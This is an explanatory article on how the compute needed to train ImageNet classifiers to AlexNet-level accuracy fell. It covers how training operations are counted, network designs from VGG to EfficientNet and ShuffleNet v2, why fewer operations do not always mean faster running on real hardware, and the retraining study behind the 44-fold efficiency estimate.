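# Algorithmic efficiency gains in image classification since AlexNet

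## ImageNet, AlexNet and how training compute is counted

Algorithmic efficiency in image classification concerns how much computation it takes to train a program to identify what a photograph shows with a given accuracy. The usual baseline is AlexNet, a neural network that won an image-recognition contest in 2012. In *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, Hernandez and Brown (2020) retrained networks and found that by 2019 a newer one could reach AlexNet's accuracy with 44 times less computation, which means the requirement had halved about every 16 months. In *Algorithmic progress in computer vision*, Erdil and Besiroglu (2022) fitted a statistical model to published results and estimated a halving every nine months, with a 95% interval of 4 to 25 months. Both estimates depend on the collection of photographs used and the convention for counting arithmetic operations.

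### The photographs and the contest

ImageNet began as an attempt to gather photographs for most of the nouns in English. Its builders took their categories from WordNet, a database that groups synonyms and arranges them in a hierarchy. *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, 2014) reports that the collection had 14,197,122 labelled images in 21,841 categories by August 2014. Studies of training efficiency use a much smaller part, the 1,000 categories and 1,281,167 training photographs of an annual contest that started in 2010. "ImageNet" usually means this smaller set, also known as ImageNet-1k, and has that meaning from here on. The set also includes 50,000 validation images and 100,000 test images whose labels the organisers do not release.

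ImageNet's builders collected candidate photographs by entering each category's synonyms into several search engines, in English and in translation. Paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk then voted on whether each photograph showed the category. Finer distinctions needed more votes, so a photograph might need five votes for "Burmese cat" but fewer for "cat". Russakovsky and colleagues checked 1,500 test images by hand and found five labeling errors. Oddly, 120 of the 1,000 categories are dog breeds, so about one test image in eight must be classified by breed.

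Each photograph has exactly one label, even if it shows several things. A picture labelled "strawberry" may also contain an apple, so a program that answers "apple" is not obviously wrong. The organisers therefore allowed five guesses per image. Top-5 accuracy is the share of test images whose label is among the five guesses, and top-1 accuracy is the share whose label is the first guess. Many papers report the error rate, which is 100% minus the accuracy. In the early contests, both measures ranked the entries identically, as did a third that penalised near misses less than larger errors, so from 2012 the organisers used top-5 alone. Among the efficiency studies, Hernandez and Brown set a top-5 target, while Erdil and Besiroglu modelled top-1 accuracy.

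### AlexNet

The winners of 2010 and 2011 fed hand-designed descriptions of image texture and shape into fairly simple classifiers, with top-5 error rates of 28.2% and 25.8%. In 2012 three researchers at the University of Toronto entered a large convolutional network that had an error rate of 15.3%, compared with 26.2% for the runner-up. The vast majority of the following year's entries were also convolutional networks.

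Such a network is a chain of layers, each of which turns one grid of numbers into another. Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton's *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* describes AlexNet's first layer as 96 filters applied to an image of 224 × 224 pixels with three colour values each. Each filter is a block of 11 × 11 × 3 = 363 adjustable numbers, or weights. The computer places the filter over a patch of the image, multiplies each weight by the pixel value beneath it and adds up the products, then moves four pixels along and repeats. A large sum means the patch resembles the filter's pattern, which in a trained first layer is typically an edge at some angle or a blob of colour. The sums form a new grid, which the next layer's filters slide over.

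A convolutional layer has few weights but needs a lot of arithmetic, because it reuses each filter at every position in its input. The standard approximation, given in *Estimating training compute of deep learning models* by the research organisation Epoch AI, puts AlexNet's first layer at about 109 million multiply-adds (one multiplication plus one addition) per image for fewer than 35,000 weights. A fully connected layer links every input to every output, so one with 4,096 inputs and 4,096 outputs has 16.8 million weights, each used once per image. The number of weights, which is how people usually quote a network's size, is therefore a poor guide to the compute needed to train it.

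AlexNet has five convolutional layers followed by three fully connected ones, the last of which gives a probability for each of the 1,000 categories. Most of its 60 million weights are in the first fully connected layer. Training started from random weights. For each batch of 128 images, the computer compared the network's output with the labels and adjusted every weight to reduce the error. Krizhevsky and colleagues trained the network for about 90 epochs, or passes through the whole training set, which took five to six days on two NVIDIA GTX 580 graphics cards. They split the network between the cards because each had only three gigabytes of memory.

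The AlexNet baseline already includes one design feature that speeds up training and another that slows it down. The first is that its neurons output zero for a negative input and otherwise pass the input on unchanged. In a test on a smaller dataset, a four-layer network with this rule reached a given training error six times faster than the same network with the older, S-shaped response. The second feature, dropout, switches off a random half of the neurons in two of the layers at each training step. It kept the network from memorising its training images but roughly doubled the number of steps.

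The winning contest entry reached its 15.3% top-5 error by averaging the predictions of seven networks, two of which had first been trained on the full ImageNet collection of some 15 million images. A single AlexNet had a top-5 error of 18.2%, or an accuracy of 81.8%. Hernandez and Brown defined "AlexNet-level accuracy" as 79.1%, the accuracy of a later re-implementation. Part of the gap between 81.8% and 79.1% arises because the original averaged its predictions over ten crops of each test image, while Hernandez and Brown used one.

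### Counting the operations in a training run

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations in one training run. For each image the computer first does a forward pass, from pixels to predicted category. It then does a backward pass, from the last layer to the first, to work out how each weight contributed to the error. The backward pass costs about twice as much as the forward one, because each layer now calls for two calculations of roughly the forward pass's size. One finds how the error depends on the layer's weights; the other finds how it depends on the layer's inputs, which the layer before needs in its turn. Changing the weights afterwards adds little, since that happens once per batch of images. One forward pass and a backward pass of double the cost make three:

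training compute = operations per forward pass × 3 × images per epoch × epochs

Epoch AI calls this a heuristic. The first layer, for instance, has no layer before it, so its backward pass needs only one of the two calculations.

Hernandez and Brown counted 0.77 billion multiply-adds for one forward pass of AlexNet. The whole run then comes to

0.77 × 10⁹ × 3 × 1.28 × 10⁶ × 90 ≈ 2.7 × 10¹⁷ multiply-adds.

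A more convenient unit is the teraflop/s-day, the work of a machine that performs a trillion operations per second for 24 hours, which is 8.64 × 10¹⁶ operations. AlexNet needed 3.1 of these, the figure that OpenAI, where Hernandez and Brown did their study, gives in its own summary. (Anyone who checks the sum against the study's appendix will find the formula printed without the 3, although the numbers include it, and a column headed "teraflop/s-days" that is really in units of 10¹⁵ operations.)

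Other published figures for the same training run are about twice as large, mainly because they count a multiply-add as two FLOPs (floating-point operations) instead of one. A multiply-add is two arithmetic operations, but graphics chips carry it out as a single instruction, and many vision papers and counting tools record it as one FLOP. Chip makers count it as two when they advertise a chip's speed. OpenAI's *AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero*, an earlier analysis of the compute behind well-known AI systems, also counted two and arrived at 4.7 × 10¹⁷ FLOPs. It checked this result against the hardware, estimating that two cards, each capable of 1.58 trillion operations per second, would perform about 5 × 10¹⁷ operations in 5.5 days at an assumed third of full speed. Erdil and Besiroglu also use 4.7 × 10¹⁷. A textbook calculation in Dive into Deep Learning's *AlexNet and Learned Image Representations*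 rounds the forward pass up to a billion multiply-adds and gets 6.5 × 10¹⁷.

| Source | Multiply-adds per image | FLOPs per multiply-add | Total for AlexNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hernandez and Brown | 0.77 billion | 1 | 2.7 × 10¹⁷ |
| OpenAI, by counting | 0.75 billion | 2 | 4.7 × 10¹⁷ |
| OpenAI, from running time | – | 2 | 5.0 × 10¹⁷ |
| Dive into Deep Learning | 1 billion | 2 | 6.5 × 10¹⁷ |

The choice of convention doesn't affect a comparison between two networks if both are counted the same way, because the factor of two cancels. Mixing conventions distorts the result. EfficientNet-b0, the 2019 network behind the 44-fold result, needed about 6.0 × 10¹⁵ multiply-adds to reach AlexNet-level accuracy. Comparing that with AlexNet's 4.7 × 10¹⁷ operations, counted under the other convention, makes the saving appear to be 78-fold.

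### Efficiency factor and halving time

The efficiency factor is the training compute of an old method divided by that of a new one at the same accuracy. For AlexNet and EfficientNet-b0 it is 44. To turn a factor into a rate, one counts how many halvings it contains and spreads them over the time that passed:

halving time = months elapsed ÷ log₂(efficiency factor)

A 44-fold reduction in compute is about 5.5 halvings. Over the 84 months from 2012 to 2019, that is one halving every 15.4 months, which Hernandez and Brown report as 16. They call it a doubling time because efficiency doubles whenever the compute requirement halves. The formula uses only the two end points, so it would give the same answer whether the savings came steadily or all in one year.

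Differences between estimates also look smaller when expressed as halving times. Over seven years, a compute requirement that halves every nine months falls roughly 650-fold, while one that halves every 16 months falls roughly 38-fold.

### Time, money and the cost of use

Operation counts leave out much of what affects the cost of training. *Compute-Efficient Deep Learning* (2022), a survey of ways to make training cheaper, points out that they omit the time a chip spends fetching data from memory, the traffic between chips, and how much of the hardware is busy. In Epoch AI's experiments, convolutional networks on single graphics cards used between 30% and 75% of the hardware's peak speed, so of two runs with identical operation counts, one could take 2.5 times as long as the other.

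Running time captures all of this, and on rented machines it is proportional to the bill, but it also depends on the particular setup. *The Efficiency Misnomer* (2021), which compares common efficiency measures, similarly notes that throughput, the number of images a system processes per second, depends strongly on the hardware and the implementation. A five-day run in 2012 and a one-hour run in 2019 might differ because of the network, the chips, the software or the number of machines. A dollar figure also depends on the price of chips and cloud rental. Hernandez and Brown chose to count operations because this better isolates improvements in method.

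Hernandez and Brown also chose to measure the compute used to train a network rather than the compute used to run it, because they cared more about which systems people could produce. Running a trained network takes one forward pass per image, and the compute for that pass can rise even as training compute falls. GoogLeNet, a network from 2014, needs 2.6 times as many operations per image as AlexNet, but it reached AlexNet-level accuracy in 8 epochs instead of 90, so training it to that point took 4.3 times less compute. A company that classifies billions of photographs a day would reasonably care more about the compute needed to run the network.

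The count covers only the final training run. Krizhevsky spent about a year adjusting and retraining AlexNet, according to the Computer History Museum, and the 3.1 teraflop/s-days figure excludes that work. The count probably leaves out more compute for some later networks than for AlexNet, because the designers of networks such as EfficientNet used automated searches that train many candidates before choosing one.

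### The comparison with Moore's law

Hernandez and Brown compare the 44-fold gain with Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. Over seven years, that is three and a half doublings, or an 11-fold increase. Better chips lower the cost of each operation and better algorithms need fewer operations, so the gains multiply. On these figures, training to AlexNet's accuracy would have cost nearly 500 times less in 2019 than in 2012.

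The 44-fold gain was measured, but the 11-fold figure for Moore's law comes from a rule of thumb that doubles transistor density every two years. Transistor density is only a proxy for the price of computation, and the chips researchers used did not improve smoothly. In Epoch AI's averages for the hardware in published papers, peak speed per chip at standard precision rose about 6-fold from 2012 to 2018 and 43-fold from 2012 to 2019, without adjusting for price. The 44-fold gain can fairly be called faster than Moore's law, but showing that it was faster than hardware progress would require better price data than the doubling rule provides.

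## How network designs from VGG to EfficientNet cut the operations per image

A network that classifies an image with less arithmetic also takes less compute to train, provided it doesn't need more epochs. Between 2014 and 2019, researchers found several ways to cut this arithmetic by redesigning the convolutional layer, which accounts for most of it.

The input to a convolutional layer is a grid with M numbers, or channels, at each position; a colour photograph has three. The output is a grid with N channels, one for each filter. A filter that is K positions wide and K high covers all M input channels, so one output number takes K² × M multiply-adds. If the output grid has height H and width W, the cost of the layer is

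multiply-adds = K² × M × N × H × W

Doubling the number of channels in every layer roughly quadruples the operations per image, because it doubles both the input channels (M) and the output channels (N). Doubling the height and width of the image also quadruples the operations.

### Smaller filters and fewer channels

*Very Deep Convolutional Networks for Large-Scale Image Recognition* (Simonyan and Zisserman, 2014) introduced VGG, a family of networks that use 3 × 3 filters throughout, whereas AlexNet's first layer uses 11 × 11 filters. Each 3 × 3 layer after the first widens the patch covered by two positions, so three in a row cover the same 7 × 7 patch as a single 7 × 7 layer. With C input and output channels, the three small layers take 3 × 9C² = 27C² multiply-adds per position, while the 7 × 7 layer takes 49C². The stack also sets negative values to zero three times instead of once,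 which lets it represent more complicated patterns. In a related test, Simonyan and Zisserman replaced each pair of 3 × 3 layers in one of their networks with a single 5 × 5 layer, and the top-1 error was 7% higher.

VGG is nevertheless a very expensive network, because its designers spent far more on extra layers and channels than the small filters saved. AlexNet's first filters move four pixels at a time, which immediately shrinks the grid to about 55 × 55. VGG's move one pixel at a time, so its second layer, with 64 channels in and 64 out, still works at the full size of the image:

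3² × 64 × 64 × 224 × 224 ≈ 1.85 billion multiply-adds.

That one layer takes more than twice as many operations as the whole of AlexNet (0.77 billion). The 16-layer VGG takes about 15.5 billion in total, about 20 times as many as AlexNet.

In *Going Deeper with Convolutions*, the 2014 paper that introduced GoogLeNet, Szegedy, Liu and colleagues aimed to keep most of their experimental networks to 1.5 billion multiply-adds per image so that the networks would be practical to use. Their main tool was the 1 × 1 filter, which computes a weighted sum of the channels at a single position. A layer of 16 such filters compresses 192 channels into 16, so a large filter placed after it has far less to process.

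GoogLeNet's first module contains an example. Its input is a 28 × 28 grid with 192 channels, and one branch applies 32 filters of 5 × 5. Done directly, this would take

5² × 192 × 32 × 28² ≈ 120 million multiply-adds.

With a compression to 16 channels first, it takes

(192 × 16 × 28²) + (5² × 16 × 32 × 28²) ≈ 2.4 million + 10.0 million = 12.4 million,

or about a tenth. This is the most favourable branch. The 3 × 3 branch compresses only from 192 channels to 96, which lowers its cost from 173 million to 101 million. The module as a whole needs 128 million multiply-adds, compared with about 303 million if its branches did no compressing. There is also a saving further on, since the uncompressed module would hand 416 channels to the next one instead of 256.

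GoogLeNet's layers total 1.5 billion multiply-adds per image, about twice as many as AlexNet's and a tenth as many as VGG's. Hernandez and Brown give a higher count for GoogLeNet, 2.6 times AlexNet's. GoogLeNet has a twelfth as many weights as AlexNet, partly because it omits the large fully connected layers near the end.

A design can also reduce the number of weights without reducing the arithmetic. Iandola, Han and colleagues (2016), in *SqueezeNet*, wanted a network small enough to send to cars over the air or to store on a chip with little memory. Their building block reduces the number of channels with 1 × 1 filters, then increases it with a mixture of 1 × 1 and 3 × 3 filters. SqueezeNet matched the accuracy of a standard copy of AlexNet with 50 times fewer weights, 4.8 megabytes instead of 240. Iandola and colleagues compared the networks by size, but applying the operation-count formula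 to the layer dimensions they list gives about 0.83 billion multiply-adds, slightly more than AlexNet. Most of the weights they eliminated were in fully connected layers, which account for little of the arithmetic. SqueezeNet also keeps its grids large until late in the network, which tends to improve accuracy but requires more arithmetic.

### Splitting the convolution in two

An ordinary convolution detects spatial patterns and combines channels in the same step, which is why K², M and N all multiply. Howard, Zhu and colleagues (2017), in *MobileNets*, built a network for phones that separates the two jobs. A depthwise layer gives each channel its own K × K filter and keeps the channels apart, at a cost of K² × M × H × W. A pointwise layer of 1 × 1 filters then combines the channels, at a cost of M × N × H × W. Dividing the sum of these by the cost of the ordinary layer gives

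cost ratio = 1/N + 1/K²

With 3 × 3 filters and 256 output channels, the split layer needs 1/256 + 1/9 ≈ 0.115 times as many operations as a standard layer, or about 8.7 times fewer. Adding output channels shrinks only the first term, so the reduction approaches ninefold but never exceeds it.

In one of MobileNet's middle layers, with 512 channels in and out on a 14 × 14 grid, splitting the convolution reduces the multiply-adds from 462 million to 52.3 million. Howard and colleagues also trained the complete network both ways. The version with ordinary convolutions needed 4,866 million multiply-adds and reached 71.7% top-1 accuracy. The split version needed 569 million, an 8.6-fold reduction, and reached 70.6%. This is better evidence than most comparisons between designs, because nearly everything except the type of convolution stayed the same.

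After the split, 95% of MobileNet's arithmetic is in the pointwise layers and only 3% in the depthwise ones, so further savings had to come from the 1 × 1 filters. *ShuffleNet* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2017) divided the channels into g groups and let each 1 × 1 filter cover only its own group, which divides the layer's operations by g. AlexNet had used the same method to split its filters between two graphics cards. If one grouped layer follows another, however, information never crosses between groups. *ShuffleNet* therefore rearranged the channels between layers so that every group receives some channels from each of the previous groups. This shuffle requires no multiplication, and in a network with eight groups it lowered the top-1 error from 37.6% to 32.4%.

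Zhang and colleagues give cost formulas for a whole building block. ResNet, a 2015 design whose shortcut connections made very deep networks trainable, has blocks that compress c channels to m, apply a 3 × 3 convolution and expand them again. Per grid position, the costs are

ResNet block: 2cm + 9m²

ShuffleNet block: 2cm/g + 9m

When 240 channels are compressed to 60, the ResNet block needs 61,200 multiply-adds per position, and the ShuffleNet block with three groups needs 10,140, about a sixth as many. Zhang and colleagues used the reduction to add channels. At 140 million multiply-adds, ShuffleNet had an error rate of 32.4%, while a half-width MobileNet with 149 million had 36.3%.

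*MobileNetV2* (2018) reverses the shape of the ResNet block, so its design is called an inverted residual. The block takes a grid with few channels, expands it to many with 1 × 1 filters, applies a depthwise convolution and compresses the result again. The last step is linear, meaning that it doesn't set negative values to zero. The middle of the block can have many channels because the number of operations in a depthwise layer grows only in proportion to the number of channels. In a block that expands 80 channels to 480 and back on a 14 × 14 grid, the two 1 × 1 layers use 7.5 million multiply-adds each and the depthwise layer uses 0.8 million, about 16 million in total. An ordinary 3 × 3 convolution with 480 channels in and out would use 406 million. MobileNetV2 uses 300 million multiply-adds per image, just over half as many as the first MobileNet, and is 1.4 percentage points more accurate.

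### Automated search and joint scaling

By 2018 designers had a stock of building blocks that needed few operations, but there were far too many ways to combine them to test by hand. In architecture search, people define the permitted choices, such as the type of block, the filter size and the number of layers and channels. A program then proposes networks, trains and scores them, and uses the scores to decide which to try next. Google used this method to find MnasNet in 2018, scoring candidates on accuracy and on running time measured on actual phones. MnasNet reached 75.2% top-1 accuracy with 315 million multiply-adds. *Comparison and Benchmarking of AI Models and Frameworks on Mobile Devices* (2020) points out in its account of MnasNet that the method finds good combinations of existing parts but doesn't invent new parts.

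Tan and Le (2019), in *EfficientNet*, searched the same set of choices but replaced the running time with a count of operations, because they weren't designing for a particular device. Their program looked for the network with the highest value of

accuracy × (multiply-adds ÷ 400 million)^−0.07

Because the exponent is small, doubling the operations lowers the score by only about 5%. A network with 75% accuracy therefore scores about the same as one that reaches 79% with twice the operations. EfficientNet-B0 had the highest score and consists mainly of MobileNetV2's inverted blocks.

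Tan and Le then worked out how to enlarge this network. Designers usually added layers, added channels or fed in larger images, and each of these brings diminishing returns by itself. Tan and Le reasoned that they belong together, since a larger image needs more layers for the network to cover it and more channels to record its finer detail. Their rule multiplies depth by 1.2, width by 1.1 and image resolution by 1.15 at each step. By the cost formula, depth counts once while width and resolution count twice, so a step raises the cost by

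1.2 × 1.1² × 1.15² ≈ 1.9,

or close to the doubling they intended. They chose the three numbers by trying combinations on the small network and reused them for the larger ones, where such a search would have been too expensive. At an equal operation count, joint scaling was about two percentage points more accurate than enlarging one dimension alone. The largest version, B7, needs 37 billion multiply-adds, 95 times as many as B0, and its top-1 accuracy is 84.3% compared with 77.1%.

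| Network | Year | Multiply-adds per image | Top-1 accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet (standard copy) | 2012 | 770 million | 57.2% |
| ResNet-50 | 2015 | 4,100 million | 76.0% |
| SqueezeNet | 2016 | 830 million | 57.5% |
| MobileNet | 2017 | 569 million | 70.6% |
| ShuffleNet (1.5× width) | 2017 | 292 million | 71.5% |
| MobileNetV2 | 2018 | 300 million | 72.0% |
| MnasNet | 2018 | 315 million | 75.2% |
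| EfficientNet-B0 | 2019 | 390 million | 77.1% |

EfficientNet-B0 is slightly more accurate than ResNet-50 and uses less than a tenth of the operations per image. The operation counts are reliable, but the accuracies come from different training recipes, and a better recipe raises accuracy without changing the count. Tan and Le credit their results to the design, the scaling rule and training settings tailored to EfficientNet, so the tenfold difference can't be attributed to the design alone.

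### Why fewer operations may not save time

Szegedy and colleagues warned in 2014 that a hundredfold cut in arithmetic could fail to speed up a network on existing machines if the remaining operations were scattered irregularly, because fetching data would take up most of the time. The networks designed for phones in 2017 and 2018 had the same problem to a lesser degree. *ShuffleNet V2* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2018) timed them on a desktop graphics card, the GTX 1080 Ti, and a phone processor, the Snapdragon 810.

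| Network | Multiply-adds | Top-1 accuracy | Graphics card, batches of 8 per second | Phone, images per second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MobileNet | 569 million | 70.6% | 247 | 6.5 |
| MobileNet (¾ width) | 325 million | 68.4% | 314 | 10.6 |
| MobileNetV2 | 300 million | 72.0% | 180 | 8.9 |
| ShuffleNet (1.5× width) | 292 million | 71.5% | 164 | 10.3 |
| ShuffleNet v2 (1.5× width) | 299 million | 72.6% | 255 | 11.8 |

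MobileNetV2 needs about half as many operations as the full-width MobileNet. It ran faster on a phone but 27% slower on a graphics card.

Ma and colleagues attribute much of the gap to memory traffic. A 1 × 1 layer with c₁ input and c₂ output channels on a grid of h × w positions performs hw × c₁c₂ multiply-adds. It reads its input and weights and writes its output, moving hw(c₁ + c₂) + c₁c₂ numbers in total. For a fixed product c₁c₂, the arithmetic stays the same, but memory traffic is lowest when c₁ and c₂ are equal. On a 56 × 56 grid, a layer with 128 channels in and 128 out moves about 0.82 million numbers. A layer with 36 in and 432 out does nearly the same arithmetic but moves 1.48 million, or 1.8 times as many. When Ma and colleagues built test networks from layers of these two shapes, the network with unequal channels ran at about half the speed on the graphics card, processing 748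 batches per second instead of 1,480. MobileNetV2's inverted blocks also use unequal channel counts, and EfficientNet's version of them expands the channels sixfold.

Grouped filters have a similar drawback. Going from one group to eight, with extra channels to keep the arithmetic constant, cut the speed on the graphics card from 2,451 batches per second to 634. Breaking a layer into many small operations also slows the network, because a graphics card is fast only when it does a lot of work in parallel. Four small convolutions in sequence ran at a third of the speed of a single one with the same operation count. The same change made hardly any difference on the phone processor, which is much less parallel. The slowdown on graphics cards is a problem for networks designed by automated search, which tend to contain many small operations.

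ShuffleNet v2 is based on these findings. Each block passes half of its channels through unchanged and processes the other half with layers of equal width and ungrouped 1 × 1 filters, then joins the halves and shuffles the channels. Of the table's four networks with about 300 million multiply-adds, it is the most accurate and the fastest on the phone. On the graphics card, only the slimmed-down MobileNet is faster, and it is four points less accurate.

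### The trouble with depthwise layers

The depthwise layer, which made MobileNet and EfficientNet cheap on paper, uses graphics cards especially badly. Lavin (2024), in *On the Efficiency of Convolutional Neural Networks*, explains this by the number of operations a layer performs for each byte it moves to or from memory. A chip can do many operations in the time it takes to fetch one byte. If a layer offers fewer than that, the chip's arithmetic units stand idle. For layers with equal numbers of input and output channels, two-byte numbers and large batches of images, Lavin's formulas give approximately

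ordinary 3 × 3 layer: 9C/2 operations per byte

pointwise layer: C/2

depthwise 3 × 3 layer: 9/2

With 256 channels, these come to 1,152, 128 and 4.5. (Lavin counts a multiply-add as two operations.) Pointwise and depthwise layers need less arithmetic but leave the input and output grids the same size, so the chip still has to move nearly as much data. Adding channels raises the ratio of arithmetic to data moved in a pointwise layer but not in a depthwise one.

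Lavin relates the operation count to the running time through a single ratio:

actual time = (operations ÷ peak speed of the chip) ÷ share of peak speed achieved

On an NVIDIA A5000 graphics card, EfficientNets achieved only 5% to 8% of peak speed. ConvNeXt, a later convolutional network that needs more operations for the same accuracy, achieved up to 35% and finished sooner. *maxDNN* (2015) describes a program that ran AlexNet's convolutional layers at 93% to 96% of peak speed on an earlier generation of cards. The percentages aren't directly comparable across generations, because special matrix-multiplication units in newer chips raised peak speed faster than memory speed grew. But they suggest that much of the reduction in arithmetic since AlexNet didn't shorten running time on graphics cards.

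On ordinary processors, more of the reduction in operations translates into shorter running times. Tan and Le timed EfficientNet-B1 against ResNet-152, which needs 16 times as many operations and is slightly less accurate. On one core of an Intel Xeon, EfficientNet-B1 took 0.098 seconds per image and ResNet-152 took 0.554, a 5.7-fold difference. Zhang and colleagues found that ShuffleNet ran about 13 times faster than AlexNet on a phone-type processor at similar accuracy, compared with the 18-fold speedup expected from the operation counts.

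Operation counts can be a poor measure of efficiency. *The Efficiency Misnomer* compares published networks and finds that EfficientNets lead when efficiency is measured by operations or weights, while Swin Transformers, a type of vision transformer, lead in images per second on a V100 graphics card. EfficientNets' lead on operations is unsurprising, since Tan and Le's search optimised for them. The measures usually agree within a family of networks, so the operation count is a reasonable guide to whether B3 will be slower than B2, but they often disagree between families. *The Efficiency Misnomer* recommends publishing all of them.

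Lavin concludes instead that the saving in arithmetic is real but is lost in standard software, which runs a network one layer at a time and sends each intermediate result to main memory and back. Lavin wrote programs that compute a whole block in one go and keep the intermediate results on the chip. ConvFirst, a new network designed together with these programs, reached 47% to 55% of peak speed and ran about four times as fast as ConvNeXt at equal accuracy.

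This result supports counting operations to measure how far methods have improved, because it shows that a slow network can become fast without any change to its arithmetic. *maxDNN* reports similar room for improvement in older designs, with NVIDIA's own library achieving only 33% to 58% of peak on AlexNet's layers on the same cards. The count sets an approximate floor on the running time for a given chip, and better software can move a network towards it. The floor is only approximate because mathematical shortcuts can compute an ordinary convolution with fewer multiplications than the formula implies. Lavin notes that programs using them have exceeded 100% of nominal peak. These shortcuts work best on large, dense layers, so they favour the older designs and narrow the gap that the counts show.

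However, someone choosing a network for a product can't rely on the floor, because Lavin's programs had to be written by hand for particular blocks and a particular make of chip, and most users run whatever their software library provides.

### Recent designs and their measured speeds

Since about 2018 many designers have optimised directly for running time. *MobileNetV4* (2024) presents networks for phone processors, graphics chips and specialised accelerators. Google found them with an improved architecture search. The most accurate reaches 87% top-1 accuracy in 3.8 milliseconds per image on the accelerator in a Pixel 8 phone. Part of this accuracy comes from distillation, in which a small network learns from the outputs of a larger one. *ReGLA* (2026) describes a family of networks, timed on an iPhone 16 Pro, that combines convolutions with a form of attention that needs less computation.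 Without distillation, its medium-sized network reaches 80.85%, about one point more than the corresponding MobileNetV4.

Which network runs fastest depends on the hardware. *Do Newer Lightweight CNNs Perform Better Under Resource Constraints?* (2026) reports tests of small networks from several generations, run one image at a time on a laptop processor and an NVIDIA L4 graphics card. The correlation between operation count and running time was 0.95 on the processor but only 0.27 on the graphics card. ResNet-18, an old design made of ordinary 3 × 3 convolutions, was the fastest on the graphics card, at 3.0 milliseconds. MobileNetV3-Small was the fastest on the processor, at 14.2 milliseconds. The small MobileNetV4 took 59% longer there, although this comparison doesn't account for differences in accuracy. RepViT-M1.0, a more recent network, took 16 milliseconds on the graphics card, 200 on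 one processor thread and 62 on four.

The ranking of vision transformers also varies by device. They did better than EfficientNets on the V100 card, but *A Study on Inference Latency for Vision Transformers on Mobile Devices* (2025) finds them consistently slower on phones than convolutional networks with similar operation counts. In one pair with about 5 billion operations each, the transformer took 1.75 times as long. Part of the reason is that transformers often use GELU, a smooth activation function whose running time depends on the input values, which a fixed operation count can't reflect.

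Designers have responded by testing on more hardware or by designing for one kind of device. *Beyond MACs* (2026) times its networks on a desktop graphics card, a Raspberry Pi 5, an iPhone 13 and NVIDIA's small Jetson TX2 board. *CPUBone* (2026) targets devices that can do little work in parallel.

Nearly all of these timings measure how long a trained network takes to run. The computation needed for training also depends on the number of epochs, which varies widely between projects. Most of the ReGLA networks trained for 300 epochs, more than three times as many as AlexNet, because the aim was the highest possible accuracy. In the 44-fold estimate, by contrast, a factor of 22 comes from EfficientNet-B0 reaching AlexNet's accuracy in far fewer epochs. The remaining factor of two comes from it needing about half as many operations per image.

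## Retraining networks to AlexNet's accuracy and the 44-fold estimate

A network's design determines its operations per image, but only a training run shows how many epochs it needs to reach a given accuracy. Papers that introduce new networks report the final accuracy but seldom the epoch at which the network passed a lower one. Hernandez and Brown therefore trained fifteen published networks and recorded how many epochs each took to match AlexNet's accuracy. For a sixteenth, EfficientNet-B0, they used figures from its designers.

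### The training runs

Most of the code came with PyTorch, a programming library for neural networks, and the versions of MobileNet and ShuffleNet came from other public sources. Hernandez and Brown kept the training settings nearly constant. They trained every network for 90 epochs on batches of 256 images, using stochastic gradient descent, the standard way of adjusting the weights after each batch. Every network also had a momentum of 0.9 and a weight decay of 0.0001.

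The learning rate, which sets the size of each change to the weights, varied more. It started at 0.01 for older designs such as VGG and GoogLeNet and at 0.1 for newer ones. AlexNet's rate then fell tenfold in steps every 30 epochs, while the rate for the other networks fell a thousandfold along a smooth curve over the whole run. Hernandez and Brown tested these choices only on ResNet-18, trying three starting rates and three total reductions, and found that PyTorch's suggested settings did best.

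*Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* set the target at the accuracy its own AlexNet reached after 90 epochs, about 79.1% top-5. For each of the other networks, it counted the compute used through the first epoch that matched or beat this accuracy. Most got there within 25 epochs, but the learning rate schedule was designed for 90. A network that reached the target in epoch 8 was therefore still training at close to its initial learning rate.

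Hernandez and Brown got their EfficientNet-B0 data from Mingxing Tan, one of the network's two designers, instead of using this procedure. Tan sent them points from its learning curve and ran an extra experiment that shortened the warm-up, the opening stretch of training in which the learning rate climbs from a low value, from the usual five epochs to one. EfficientNet-B0 reached AlexNet's accuracy in four epochs.

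### The record-holders

Six of the sixteen networks needed less compute than any earlier one in the sample, counting AlexNet as the starting point.

| Network | Date | Epochs | Multiply-adds per image | Training compute (10¹⁵ multiply-adds) | Efficiency factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | June 2012 | 90 | 0.77 billion | 266.1 | 1 |
| GoogLeNet | September 2014 | 8 | 2.00 billion | 61.4 | 4.3 |
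| MobileNet | April 2017 | 11 | 0.57 billion | 24.0 | 11 |
| ShuffleNet | July 2017 | 24 | 0.14 billion | 12.9 | 21 |
| ShuffleNet v2 | June 2018 | 20 | 0.14 billion | 10.8 | 25 |
| EfficientNet-B0 | May 2019 | 4 | 0.39 billion | 6.0 | 44 |

The headline number is easy to rework, because the number of training images and the factor of three for the backward pass are the same for every network and cancel:

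(90 × 0.77) ÷ (4 × 0.39) = 69.3 ÷ 1.56 ≈ 44

OpenAI's *Algorithmic Efficiency SOTA Submissions*, the public table of records that accompanied the study, lists AlexNet's total training compute as 3.1 teraflop/s-days and EfficientNet-B0's as 0.069. The study's appendix gives AlexNet's figure as 266.1 with the wrong unit label, but this doesn't affect the ratios.

Hernandez and Brown took each network's operation count from its own paper if the paper gave one, and otherwise used a counting program. For ShuffleNet, the paper gave 0.14 billion multiply-adds and the program counted 0.15 billion. Using the program's count instead would reduce ShuffleNet's factor from 21 to 19.

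The other ten networks set no records:

| Network | Epochs | Multiply-adds per image | Training compute (10¹⁵ multiply-adds) | Efficiency factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-11 | 12 | 7.98 billion | 367.7 | 0.7 |
| Wide ResNet-50 | 7 | 11.46 billion | 308.0 | 0.9 |
| ResNet-50 | 8 | 3.86 billion | 118.6 | 2.2 |
| ResNet-34 | 9 | 3.43 billion | 118.5 | 2.2 |
| ResNeXt-50 | 7 | 4.29 billion | 115.3 | 2.3 |
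| ResNet-18 | 15 | 1.70 billion | 97.9 | 2.7 |
| DenseNet-121 | 8 | 2.70 billion | 82.9 | 3.2 |
| SqueezeNet 1.1 | 53 | 0.36 billion | 73.1 | 3.6 |
| MobileNetV2 | 16 | 0.33 billion | 20.2 | 13 |
| ShuffleNet v2 (1.5× width) | 13 | 0.31 billion | 15.4 | 17 |

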